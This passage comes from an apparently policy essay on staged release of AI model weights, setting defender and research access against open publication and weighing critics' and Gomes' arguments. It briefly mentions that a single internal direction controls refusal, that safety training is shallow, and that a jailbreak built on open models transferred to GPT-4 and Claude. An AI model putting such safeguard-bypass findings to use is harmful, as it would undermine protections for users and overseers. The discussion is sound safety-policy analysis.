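- **Early access for defenders.** Selected organizations use the hosted model to find and patch weaknesses. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in a program called Project Glasswing. Software companies get a similar private period when a researcher reports a flaw to them before publishing it.
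- **Hosted fine-tuning.** Vetted defenders train the model on their own data while the weights stay on the provider's servers. This allows more misuse than ordinary access but less than publishing the weights.
- **Research access.** Vetted safety researchers examine the weights and internal workings under controlled conditions.
- **Monitored public access.** Anyone can use the hosted model, and the developer watches for kinds of misuse that might grow once the controls are gone.

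The weights may then be published, but not automatically. Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence would justify each step or how to measure whether defenders are ready. Without such criteria, a developer could keep a model at one stage indefinitely or move it to the next because a set date had arrived. The company sells hosted fine-tuning through its Tinker service, so it has a business interest in that stage.

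A common objection is that staging gives a few companies power over everyone else's defenses. They decide who counts as a defender, and can refuse a competitor, a foreign hospital or an unknown volunteer. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes promoting access in some cases, managing it in others and denying it by default in the most sensitive, and typically expects defenders to be more mature before they get more capable models. This is a sensible way to prevent leaks, but it also means that the least protected organizations may get the best tools last. antirez objects more broadly that a few chief executives are making choices for humanity without the background or legitimacy, and wants an international safety body that governments recognize. Such a body could take over the vetting, which would meet the objection better than each company promising to be fair.

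Alexander is concerned that without open weights, an AI cannot truly belong to its user, who can use it only on a company's terms. Fairer vetting would not remove this concern. A person who values independence from the company loses something at every stage before the last.

Staging may also prevent useful research. According to Thinking Machines, researchers had to study open weights directly to learn how shallow refusals are. They found, for example, that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls refusal, and that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Vetted access would allow such work, but only by researchers the developer chose to admit.

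However, much of this research doesn't need the most dangerous model. Seger and colleagues describe an attack that researchers developed using the weights of two modest open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, and that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. Researchers can evidently learn a good deal about stronger closed models by studying weaker open ones, though the same example shows that attackers can too. Some research does need the strongest model's weights, such as finding out how dangerous fine-tuning could make the model, but a developer should want that research finished before publishing the weights.

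### Whether restriction makes things worse

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open models can reduce safety. Most countries lack the computing power to train leading models, so open weights are one of the main ways they can get AI that they control. If governments restrict open weights without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to informal channels and to providers that Western regulators can't reach. Authorities would then see less of how people use AI, and many countries would depend more on foreign companies.

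The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. In both cases people evaded restrictions on things that already exist, which doesn't show that they can get around a developer's decision to keep a new model private. Users can switch only to models that someone has made available. Publishing the weights also doesn't bring use back under supervision. Gomes accepts that the openness that gives countries control also lets people remove safeguards, and proposes building checks into AI chips, but existing chips without those checks would stay in use for years.

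Gomes' argument is strongest against a ban that offers no alternative. Gomes expects that monitored services with subsidized access would keep a larger share of use visible to auditors. Such services resemble the middle stages of a staged release. A Semafor commentary takes a compatible view on practical grounds, calling enforcement of a ban on Chinese open models futile and recommending preparation now for powerful models without guardrails.

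antirez adds that closed models are only a few terabytes of data, and that one person with access and the wrong goals could leak them. In his view leaks are the real danger, because developers test open models before release and similarly capable hosted models are usually available first. A leak would indeed end the benefit of waiting, and defenders would have no warning. But a leak is only possible, whereas publication makes the weights available to attackers for certain. The risk of one is a reason for the developer to secure the weights and to give defenders access early, while the model is still private.
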